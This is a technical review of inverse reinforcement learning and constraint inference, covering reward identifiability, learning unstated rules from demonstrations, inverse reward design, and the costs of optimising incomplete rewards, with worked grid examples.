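Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, counted how much of the reward an expert's policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, even if the learner knows the policy perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states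 and actions, including continuous ones.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a changed world

A person can also say which of two trajectories is better, as people do when they rate a language model's answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out, for each kind of data, which changes to the reward would go unnoticed even with an unlimited amount of it.

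| Data | Changes that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal expert | Any that keep the same best actions in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert | Potential shaping, redistribution between outcomes, and any change to steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and any change to steps nobody can reach |
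| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Any change to impossible steps |

*Redistribution* applies when one action has several possible outcomes. If an action leads equally often to two outcomes, its average reward is 2 whether the outcomes give rewards of 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, so an expert would behave the same way in both cases.

Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, partly because people make mistakes. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person picks the worse of two trajectories more often when their values are close, so a learner can use the error rate to estimate how far apart the values are. Without errors, comparisons would show only which trajectory is better. This advantage depends on people making errors exactly as the model assumes, and on enough data to measure the error rates.

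Ambiguity in demonstrations does little harm while the world stays the same, because any reward that fits them still leads to an optimal policy. It can matter when the world changes. Suppose a second action reliably earns 3, which beats the uncertain action's average of 2. If the uncertain action's first outcome starts occurring nine times in ten, that action is worth 3.6 under the rewards of 4 and 0 but still 2 under the rewards of 2 and 2, so the best action now depends on which rewards are correct. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new world responds differently to an action, demonstrations from the old world are compatible with any expected reward for that action in the new one.

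Potential shaping remains harmless in a new world if the learner applies the formula to each step as it happens. But many learners store one reward for each state and action, regardless of where the action leads. In the three-state example, such a learner may have stored 9 for turning left at A and 8 for turning right. If the road then changes so that left also leads directly to C, the learner will still turn left, even though left now earns 0 under the original reward and right earns 8. Storing a separate reward for each outcome wouldn't solve the problem, because the recordings contain no examples of turning left and arriving at C from which to learn that reward.

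Rawat and Rust describe an experiment that shows the same failure. Researchers used demonstrations to train a simulated four-legged ant to walk, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose learned reward depended on how the original body moved, but it learned to crawl with a method that separated the reward from the shaping term. This separation is guaranteed to work only if actions have predictable results and the true reward depends on the state alone. Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer is therefore true of the expert's actual reward, but not necessarily of the one a learner infers.

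The same difficulty affects safety rules. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that learning a single reward that includes an expert's constraint requires fewer samples than inferring the constraint separately, but the resulting policy may be unsafe in a new environment.

### What narrows the set

If a change to the environment exposes the difference between two rewards, watching experts in both environments can help to tell them apart. In the altered three-state example, a walker with the original reward would turn right, which the stored values of 9 and 8 don't predict. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, provided the experts share the same reward. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount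 to every reward changes no decision in their setting. Demonstrations from two experts who discount the future at different rates can also be enough.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives developers a way to calculate whether two experts are "sufficiently different". Each expert's policy determines the reward except for n unknown numbers, one per state. Since both experts have the same reward, setting the two expressions for it equal gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The matrix depends on the environments and the discount rates but not on what the experts do, so a developer who knows how the environments work can check its rank before recording any demonstrations.

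If part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, the reward cannot be fully identified, however many experts the learner observes. For example, an expert may like sunshine, but because no action affects the weather, the preference has no effect on behaviour. Missing this preference does no harm unless the learned reward is later used where actions can change the weather.

Otherwise, the developer has to assume something about the reward. Economists often fix the reward for one action in advance. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, researchers assumed that quitting was worth zero, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their hope for better ones later. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too, even though it fits the behaviour perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification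 In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favours rewards with a simple mathematical structure, such as those that are mostly zero.

Some researchers aim to recover less than the true reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which two experts provide enough information to act optimally in a third environment, even when the reward remains ambiguous. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads a player to respond to others approximately as the true reward would.

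### When the expert may be irrational

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into actions. But people make systematic mistakes. A person who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have lost on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. A learner that doesn't know the planner has to infer it together with the reward, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. Several absurd pairs fit every person perfectly:

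- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and the planner always picks the worst action.

More observation can't show which pair is right, because all three remain compatible with the person's behaviour even when the learner can predict everything the person will do. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Given a program for the person's behaviour, each absurd pair takes only a few more lines. A sensible account of what the person wants and where they go wrong takes many more, because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, it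 would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

This result is about what a learner can infer without assumptions, but people evidently make some, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation, and hope that a small number of these will be enough for a machine. They mention a promising attempt in which the learner starts with a model of a noisily rational planner, then adjusts it to fit a person with systematic biases.

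Modest assumptions eliminate much of the ambiguity. If the learner assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out reversed preferences and the absence of preferences. It still can't rule out a reward for doing exactly what one does, under which everyone acts perfectly. To exclude that, the learner must also assume something about the reward, for instance that it depends on results and not on actions. But that assumption would also exclude any rule about how to do a task, such as that cooks should wash their hands before touching food.

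### Tasks with an order

Even if a learner could identify the reward, that reward might not express the procedure. Abel and colleagues' two-state example, in which every policy but one was acceptable, showed that some tasks have no matching reward. A task that requires steps in a particular order can have the same problem.

A corridor has q at its left end and p at its right end. A walker starts in the middle and has to visit q, then p. It needs to go left from the middle at first and right later, but if the state records only the walker's position, a policy assigns the middle the same action, or the same odds of each action, every time. A reward for arriving at p can't help, because it is the same whether or not the walker has been to q. Adding a reward at q lets the walker go back and collect it repeatedly.

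Inverse reinforcement learning also fails here. Rolland and colleagues note that the method assumes the expert is maximising some reward. An expert in the corridor passes through the middle twice, going left once and right once. To a learner that sees only positions, the expert seems not to care which way to go.

The usual solution is to add a memory to the state, here a single yes-or-no entry for whether the walker has visited q. A reward can then depend on arriving at p with the entry set to yes. For a list of seven stops in a fixed order, the memory multiplies the number of states by 8, because it only has to record how many stops the walker has made. If the walker has to make all seven stops but can do so in any order, the memory multiplies the number of states by 128.

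Preconditions often don't need this extra memory, because the current state already shows whether they have been met. For example, someone who has fetched the keys is holding them. But when nothing forces two steps to happen in a particular order, the final state may not show which came first. A cook who washes their hands only after preparing the meal ends up with the same meal and the same clean hands as one who washed them first.

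Instead of building the memory by hand, a developer can write the task in a language based on *temporal logic*, whose formulas describe sequences of events with operators such as "eventually" and "always". Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, express a task for a drone as

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

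The semicolon means "and then", O is an obstacle, and ∧ means "and". Their tool, SPECTRL, converts the formula into a *task monitor*, a small machine that records which steps the drone has completed, how close it has come to the obstacle and how low its fuel has fallen. The tool adds this record to the state and produces a reward that gives partial credit for progress. Policies trained this way succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task tested. A formula like this can include the order of the steps and a rule that the world doesn't enforce, but a person has to write it.

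A learner can also infer such a formula from demonstrations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2018) starts with a pool of candidate specifications and uses the maximum-entropy principle to find which is most probable given the demonstrations. A candidate gains support if the expert satisfies it much more often than someone acting at random would.

In the corridor, the candidates might be "q, then p" and "both, in any order". Suppose ten recorded walkers all go to q first. The two ends are equally far from the start, so walkers with no rule about order should choose q first about half the time, and all ten would do so only once in 1,024 cases. The recordings therefore strongly favour "q, then p". If q were closer to the start, walkers might go there first just to save time, and the same recordings would be much weaker evidence of a rule.

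## Inferring constraints from demonstrations and a known reward

If an expert takes a long route when a shorter one would get more reward, there is probably a rule against the shorter one. To notice this, a learner needs a demonstration as well as the reward, since the reward alone would lead it to take the shortcut. It also couldn't tell that the expert had made a detour without knowing the reward. *Inverse constraint learning* infers the rules that the expert obeyed by comparing the demonstration with the behavior that would have got the most reward.

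The comparison can reveal unenforced rules, which a learner can't discover by trial and error. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove the basic inference in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. If the expert earns as much as the rules allow, and other actions from the same state would have led to a higher total, then at least one of those actions must break a rule. The proof doesn't identify which action breaks the rule, or what the rule is.

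### How much a few routes can show

Demonstrations can provide evidence of a rule even when following it doesn't reduce the expert's reward. On the five-by-five grid, all 70 shortest routes earn the same reward, and 34 of them avoid the centre. If the expert picks evenly among the allowed shortest routes, each has a probability of 1/70 without a rule, and a rule against the centre raises the probability of each remaining route to 1/34. Five recorded routes that all avoid the centre are therefore (70/34)⁵, or about 37, times as likely with the rule as without it.

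The same five routes may also avoid the top left corner, but only one possible route in 70 goes there, so they favour a rule against that corner by (70/69)⁵, or about 1.07 to 1. It would take about 250 routes that avoid the corner to reach 37 to 1.

The observer has to combine these ratios with what they believed beforehand. An observer who gave the rule about the centre a 1% chance before seeing the routes should give it about 27% afterwards.

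Scobee and Sastry apply this reasoning to any task with a known reward and predictable results. They use the maximum-entropy formula, in which better-paid trajectories are more probable, but count only the trajectories that the rules allow. For a set of constraints C and N demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N that all obey it,

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C allows. The top of the fraction is fixed, so the learner can only raise the probability by making Z(C) smaller. The best constraints are those that remove the most probable trajectories without removing any that the expert demonstrated.

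A learner that may propose any set of rules will always ban everything the expert didn't do, because that makes the recording most probable. After one recorded route, a rule against the centre makes the recording about twice as probable as it was with no rules. A ban on all 16 cells that the route misses leaves no other route, which makes the recording 70 times as probable.

The developer can prevent this by supplying a short list of plausible rules, or by subtracting a penalty for each rule in the set. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty version, in which the developer has to choose the penalty's weight. Trying every combination of rules would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry add one rule at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next rule would improve the fit by less than a threshold. The first i rules chosen this way remove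 at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i times as much probability as the best i rules would. This bound is 75% for two rules and never falls below 63%.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It found rules about cells, actions and types of terrain, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. Missing such a rule matters only if the learner later gets a task with a goal in the other direction.

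They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but could have added more false rules.

### A policy player and a constraint player

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood and extends the approach to continuous tasks, where a learner can't check each state separately. Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two programs. The *policy player* chooses a policy, and the *constraint player* chooses a cost function c from a class that the developer has specified. Each round goes as follows:

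1. The constraint player proposes a cost function.
2. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward whose total cost is no higher than the expert's. To do this, it maximises r − λc and raises the weight λ whenever the cost is too high.
3. The constraint player compares all the policies so far with the expert, and picks the cost function that charges those policies the most relative to the expert.

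In step 3, the constraint player chooses c to maximise the sum of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over the policies π so far, where π_E is the expert's policy. A term subtracted from this sum stops c from swinging back and forth between rounds.

Suppose the expert on the grid uses the 34 permitted routes equally often. If the policy player starts with no penalties and picks evenly among all 70 routes, it crosses the centre 51% of the time, while the expert never does. This difference is larger than at any other cell, so the constraint player penalises the centre most, which gives the policy player a reason to avoid it.

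Kim and colleagues proved that, in a task of T steps, at least one of the proposed cost functions leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule by at most ε̄T more than the expert does. The term ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how much better it would have done per round by keeping to the single best choice throughout. Standard algorithms bring this regret towards zero as the rounds continue.

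The reward guarantee holds because the expert's policy always meets the limit in step 2, so the policy player can always get at least as much reward as the expert. The safety guarantee holds because the constraint player's regret is small. If the policies kept breaking the true rule, the constraint player could have done much better by choosing that rule every time, and its regret would be large. This argument works only if the developer's class of cost functions contains the true rule.

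The expert has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal. The guarantee covers only the learner's behavior on this task. Two cost functions that differ only in places neither the expert nor the learner goes will do equally well, so the learner may learn the wrong rule and still act safely.

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged ant, with 20 demonstrations for each of two rules: a speed limit of 0.75 and a sloping boundary that the ant must not cross. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006 and the slope by less than 0.001. For comparison, they adapted an earlier method that estimates the constraint only once, and it was off by 0.246 and 0.311. The learner also earned slightly more than the expert on both tasks. But these rules were easy to recover, because the researchers had specified the form of each in advance, as a limit on speed or a straight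 boundary.

### Why one task gives too many rules

In this game, the learner again tends to ban every state missing from the demonstrations. Many reinforcement learning algorithms encourage some randomness in the policy, so the policy player occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player gains by penalizing any of these states that the expert didn't visit, whether or not a rule forbids it.

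Kim and colleagues address this by using demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same rules. Each task has its own policy player, and a single constraint player has to find one cost function for all the tasks. If an expert on any task enters a cell, the constraint player can no longer forbid that cell.

On the grid, a walker who follows the bottom edge and the right side leaves 16 cells unvisited. A second walker, whose errand is straight up the left side, reduces that to 12. A third walks along the top edge, which leaves nine cells, the centre and the eight around it. Errands through those eight would leave only the centre. The learner needs to see varied errands, because a thousand more walks along the bottom edge wouldn't clear any more cells.

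Kim and colleagues also tested this with the ant in a ten-by-ten maze. The ant could walk through the walls without losing any reward, so the walls were an unenforced rule. The learner never trained in the maze with its real walls. It received demonstrations from experts that reached ten different goals without walking through the walls.

With one goal, the learned map contained all 36 wall cells but also marked 15 open cells as walls, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate map for each goal and averaging the ten maps still left 16 false wall cells. When the constraint player combined the data from all ten goals, the final map matched the real one.

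Recovering a rule exactly in every possible situation takes far more experts. A cost function assigns a number to each state-action pair. An expert's total cost is the sum of these numbers, weighted by how often the expert takes that action in that state. If every expert goes right up to the limit, they all have the same total cost, so comparing two experts gives one equation. With as many suitably different experts as state-action pairs, there are just enough equations to determine all the numbers up to an overall scale. For 25 cells and two actions, that means 50 expert policies.

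Each of the 50 experts would also have to be optimal and give up some reward to obey the rule. An expert with no reason to break the rule provides no information about where the limit is. Kim and colleagues therefore consider exact recovery unrealistic. They show instead that a learner can be nearly as safe as the experts on average if new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. The learner could still break the rule badly on an unusual task.

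### Penalties and constraints in a new task

Since the policy player maximises r − λc, a developer could replace the separate constraint with a single learned correction to the reward. The learner then adds this correction to r and maximises the total, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues, who found that the single correction needs fewer samples, also calculated the difference. Their upper limit for learning a separate constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount. That is 100 times as many samples when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 times when it is 0.99. The extra samples go towards estimating which actions would have paid better than the expert's, because those are the ones a rule must forbid. (Since these are upper limits, the difference in practice may be smaller.)

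The correction may stop working when the task changes. Suppose a safe route earns a reward of 5 and a forbidden shortcut earns 10. The expert takes the safe route, and the learner infers a penalty of 6 for the shortcut.

| | Safe route | Shortcut with the penalty | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a separate constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Safe route | Safe route |
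| New task, where the shortcut pays 15 | 5 | 15 − 6 = 9 | Shortcut | Safe route |

Any penalty above 5 explains the expert's choice in the original task, so the demonstrations don't show that the new task requires a penalty above 10. The developer could choose a very large penalty to be safe, but that means deciding in advance that no reward would justify breaking the rule.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grids. The reward for reaching the target was 1 in the original grids and between 2 and 15 in the new ones, where the learner's moves also took it somewhere unintended more often. The correction produced good behaviour sooner in the original grids, but in the new ones it led the learner into forbidden cells, while the separate constraint kept the learner out of them.

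The proof that a constraint carries over to another environment applies only to hard constraints, and only to actions that are forbidden in both environments. With a soft constraint, a change in the environment can make violations more frequent. When only the rewards change, however, a soft constraint still carries over better than a correction does.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth view the correction more favourably in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that if the class of cost functions includes every positive multiple of each function, it already contains λc, so learning λ separately adds a layer of computation but no new solutions.

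The comparison of the two approaches used five simulated robot tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the rules mostly limit how far the robot may move in one direction. The basic version of the correction broke the rules less often than an established constraint method and earned about as much reward or more before the first violation. An improved version earned clearly more reward and also broke the rules less often by most measures. Results varied a lot between tasks and training runs. The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

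These results come from the environments where the experts gave their demonstrations, so they don't contradict the failures that Yue and colleagues found in new environments. Hugessen and colleagues also argue that the correction can carry over if the developer turns it back into a constraint. In the example, the learned penalty of 6 marks the shortcut as forbidden, but it shouldn't stay fixed at 6 on the new task. The learner calculates a new weight λ for it, which must exceed 10/6, or about 1.7, to make the safe route better again.

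This correction works only if it applies to the forbidden behaviour. Raising the safe route's reward from 5 to 11 explains the original choice just as well, since the shortcut's reward is 10, but it doesn't mark the shortcut as forbidden. Hugessen and colleagues guard against this by favouring costs that are positive in general but close to zero in states the experts visited.

A separate constraint can also fail if the learner's actions have different effects from the demonstrator's. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s². A careful driver never gets closer than 25 metres to a wall at that speed,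 so the learner infers a rule against doing so. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop and can still crash while obeying the rule. With better brakes, the rule would be stricter than necessary.

### Results on harder tasks

In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested several methods on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task by people at a keyboard. The demonstrators never broke a rule. The table shows average reward followed by average cost, where a lower cost means fewer or less serious violations. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the rules. VICRL, the method introduced with the 2022 benchmark, estimates a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one.

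| Task | SAC, no constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros propose SafeQIL, which estimates whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations instead of inferring a rule. If the state doesn't resemble them, SafeQIL limits the value the learner can assign to it. This makes the learner cautious about everything unfamiliar, so it earns less reward.

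None of the learners matched the people's zero cost. VICRL came close on the circling task, where the rule is a simple boundary. On the goal task, VICRL seems to have had little effect on cost. Its cost was higher than that of SAC, which ignores the rules, but VICRL is built on a different algorithm, PPO, which had a cost of 57 to 61 on that task without constraints. Results varied widely between the three training runs, especially on the button task.

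Zhang and colleagues try to get more information from each demonstration. Their program uses the demonstrations to learn how the world responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and simulates the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the program treats it as a likely rule violation. This way, the program can collect examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone breaking a rule.

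In four simulated mazes, the program's map of the forbidden area overlapped the true one by an average of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method tested scored 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could include violations. On five robot tasks, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. For one of the simulated ants, violations fell from 88 to 3 steps in every 1,000.

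When the developers specified the form of the rule, a single demonstration could be enough to infer it. The program estimated a boundary at −3 to be at −2.98 for one robot but −2.05 for another. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task method by Kim and colleagues. It uses the inferred constraint to train a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a system within a safe set of states. Like most work in this area, it assumes the learner knows the reward for each task.

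### When the reward is unknown or the expert misses something

Some methods try to infer constraints without a known reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the study with the driving example, permits only mixtures of behaviour that experts have already shown. This is safe, but Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can't generalise much and may do very badly on a new task.

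Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer the rewards and the rules together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, estimates a reward for each group, and then looks for cells that no group enters. They tested it with two types of simulated walker. One prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, but neither may enter water.

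On a five-by-five grid, the method's error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a known reward and a single type of expert. Separating the two types of walker seems to explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues had the method treat all the walkers as one group, the error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two groups in the same test. The method still wrongly marked some ordinary cells as forbidden when neither type of walker had any reason to visit them.

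Most of the other methods depend on the reward being right. Suppose the walkers on the original grid avoid the centre because they like the view from the edge. A learner that assumes all routes have the same reward will still favour a rule against the centre by 37 to 1. To tell a preference from a rule, it would need to see the walkers do a task in which crossing the centre brings a much higher reward. Walkers who only like the view would cross if the extra reward were large enough, unlike those obeying a strict rule.

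An expert who doesn't know about a shortcut can cause the same mistake, and raising the reward won't reveal the mistake. The expert will keep taking the longer route, and the learner will become more and more confident that the shortcut is forbidden.

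## Inferring constraints that nobody stated or demonstrated

Trial and error can't reveal an unenforced rule, such as the one against crossing the red centre cell of the five-by-five grid. To see why, compare two worlds. In world A the rule exists, and in world B the paint is only decoration. Every action has the same possible outcomes in both, with the same probabilities and the same rewards. Now take any history h of states, actions and rewards. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the learner was to choose each action, given what it had seen so far, and how likely the world was to respond as it did. All of these factors are the same in both worlds, so

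P(h | A) = P(h | B)

Evidence changes the odds of a rule only if the rule makes that evidence more or less probable. A learner that gave the rule a 1% chance at the start will therefore still give it 1% after a million attempts, no matter how it chooses its actions, unless the rule changes something the learner can observe, as a wall or a fine would. By contrast, five recorded routes that avoided the centre raised the same 1% to 27%.

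A learner that correctly infers a rule nobody stated or demonstrated must have either other evidence for it or a prior that favors it. A learner can also avoid the cell that the rule would forbid as a precaution, without determining whether the rule exists.

### What people write down

The most direct evidence would be a complete statement from the person who sets the task. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can provide one. Participants watched a video of a simple task, such as a robot moving a suitcase, then tried to specify a goal or reward that would produce the same behaviour. In the main study, 15 people did this for three tasks each. Only 18% of their goals were correct, compared with 47% of their rewards.

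Participants more often put in too much than left things out, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues had expected. The most common mistake was to include an intermediate step in the goal. For example, a participant might require the robot to be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video, so no plan could satisfy the goal. They were trying to describe a procedure in a format that can only express an end state. In a small follow-up where the videos highlighted which facts stopped being true along the way, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct.

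However, the study can't show what people forget, because the interface listed all six or seven facts that participants could use. Participants didn't have to think of the vase in the corridor unprompted, as someone writing a reward from scratch would.

### The stated reward as a clue

Even an incomplete reward contains some information about what its author wanted, especially if the learner knows which situations the author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't mention lava. When the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, it has no reason to go around if it takes the reward literally.

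Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well, by her own standards, in the environment she was thinking of:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down and w* is the set she intended. The vector φ records how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot accumulates in Alice's environment when it follows w̃. A larger β means Alice is better at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible w*.

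Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever she wrote, and the intended weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as before. Her failure to mention lava is not evidence about its intended weight, so the robot shouldn't treat lava as harmless.

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose the direct route earns 10 plus the weight on lava, a detour earns 8, and the robot considers weights of −20, 0 and 20 equally likely. A robot that maximises its average reward drives into the lava, because the direct route earns 10 on average. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the direct route could earn −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and in their simulated grids the robot mostly avoided lava, even when it had no lava detector and received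 only raw sensor readings. It did less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to both find weights that reproduced the behaviour those labels led to and work out how uncertain the weights were.

A robot that plans this way also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot could ask the designer instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) developed that idea.

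The method helps only with things that were absent when the designer wrote the reward. If the lava had already been there and Alice had forgotten it, her reward would have sent the robot through it in the environment she wrote the reward for. The robot would then conclude that she probably didn't mind. The same goes for the plates in a kitchen that the owner knows well, and for the red cell if it was already red.

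### The state of the world as a clue

People leave traces of what they care about. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room to a purple door, with a vase in the way. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but people have been walking around the room for some time and it is still intact. If they didn't care about it, somebody would probably have broken it by now.

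The method is inverse reinforcement learning with only the last frame of the recording. The robot looks for the reward weights θ that make the present state s₀ most probable, adding up every past that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ)

Suppose a vase stands in the centre cell of the grid and breaks if anyone walks through. People who don't care about the vase pick evenly among the 70 routes, so it survives each trip with probability 34/70. People who do care never break it. After five trips, an intact vase is (70/34)⁵, or about 37, times as likely if people care than if they don't. Five recorded routes give the same ratio, but here nobody had to record anything. If the vase is still intact after ten trips, an observer who initially thought there was a 1% chance that people care should be about 93% sure that they do.

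The robot needs to know roughly how many trips there were, and that walking into a vase breaks it. Breaking the rule also has to leave a trace. A painted cell looks the same whether or not anyone has crossed it, so the robot can't infer the rule from the cell's present state. Speeding and reading someone's private letters usually leave no trace either.

In their own tests, Shah and colleagues found another gap in what the robot could infer. They placed a vase on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between the person's starting point and her destination. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot inferred almost nothing and broke it. Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around the vase. It therefore treated the intact vase as some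 evidence that she cared about it.

The method wouldn't infer that people value something that is in good condition for reasons unrelated to anyone's efforts. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving everything as it is, which conflicts with any task that requires a change.

The 2019 tests used small grids in which a program could enumerate every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots by training networks to run the simulation backwards from the present state. In some cases a single state was enough to reproduce a skill, such as a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, though the state included each joint's speed as well as its position. They warn that states can't replace other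 information about what people want. For example, a messy room may belong to someone who likes it tidy but has been too busy to clean it.

### The cost of leaving something out

If a learner can't find out what the reward omits, it matters how much harm the omission can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a robot whose reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. People's total utility is the sum of the four attributes, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100.

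Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Stated reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated reward keeps rising, while total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could have traded some of that attribute for more of a rewarded one.

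Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. People must want more of every attribute, the attributes must compete for limited resources, and pushing any attribute far enough up or down must make the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. Under these conditions, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising *any* incomplete reward eventually takes utility below that level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

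The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about competition. That assumption holds for clickbait, which takes attention away from something else, but not for making toast, which doesn't use up plates. A robot that ignores plates breaks them only when they are in its way, so the theorem doesn't imply that every omission ends in disaster.

One remedy in the paper is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the stated reward is a real gain. In the table, that would keep diversity and well-being at 7, leaving no room for revenue and engagement to rise above 1 each. The robot would leave things as they were, although a total of 20 was available. Another remedy is for people to keep revising the reward as the world changes, which can work if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to respond.

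### Penalties for side effects

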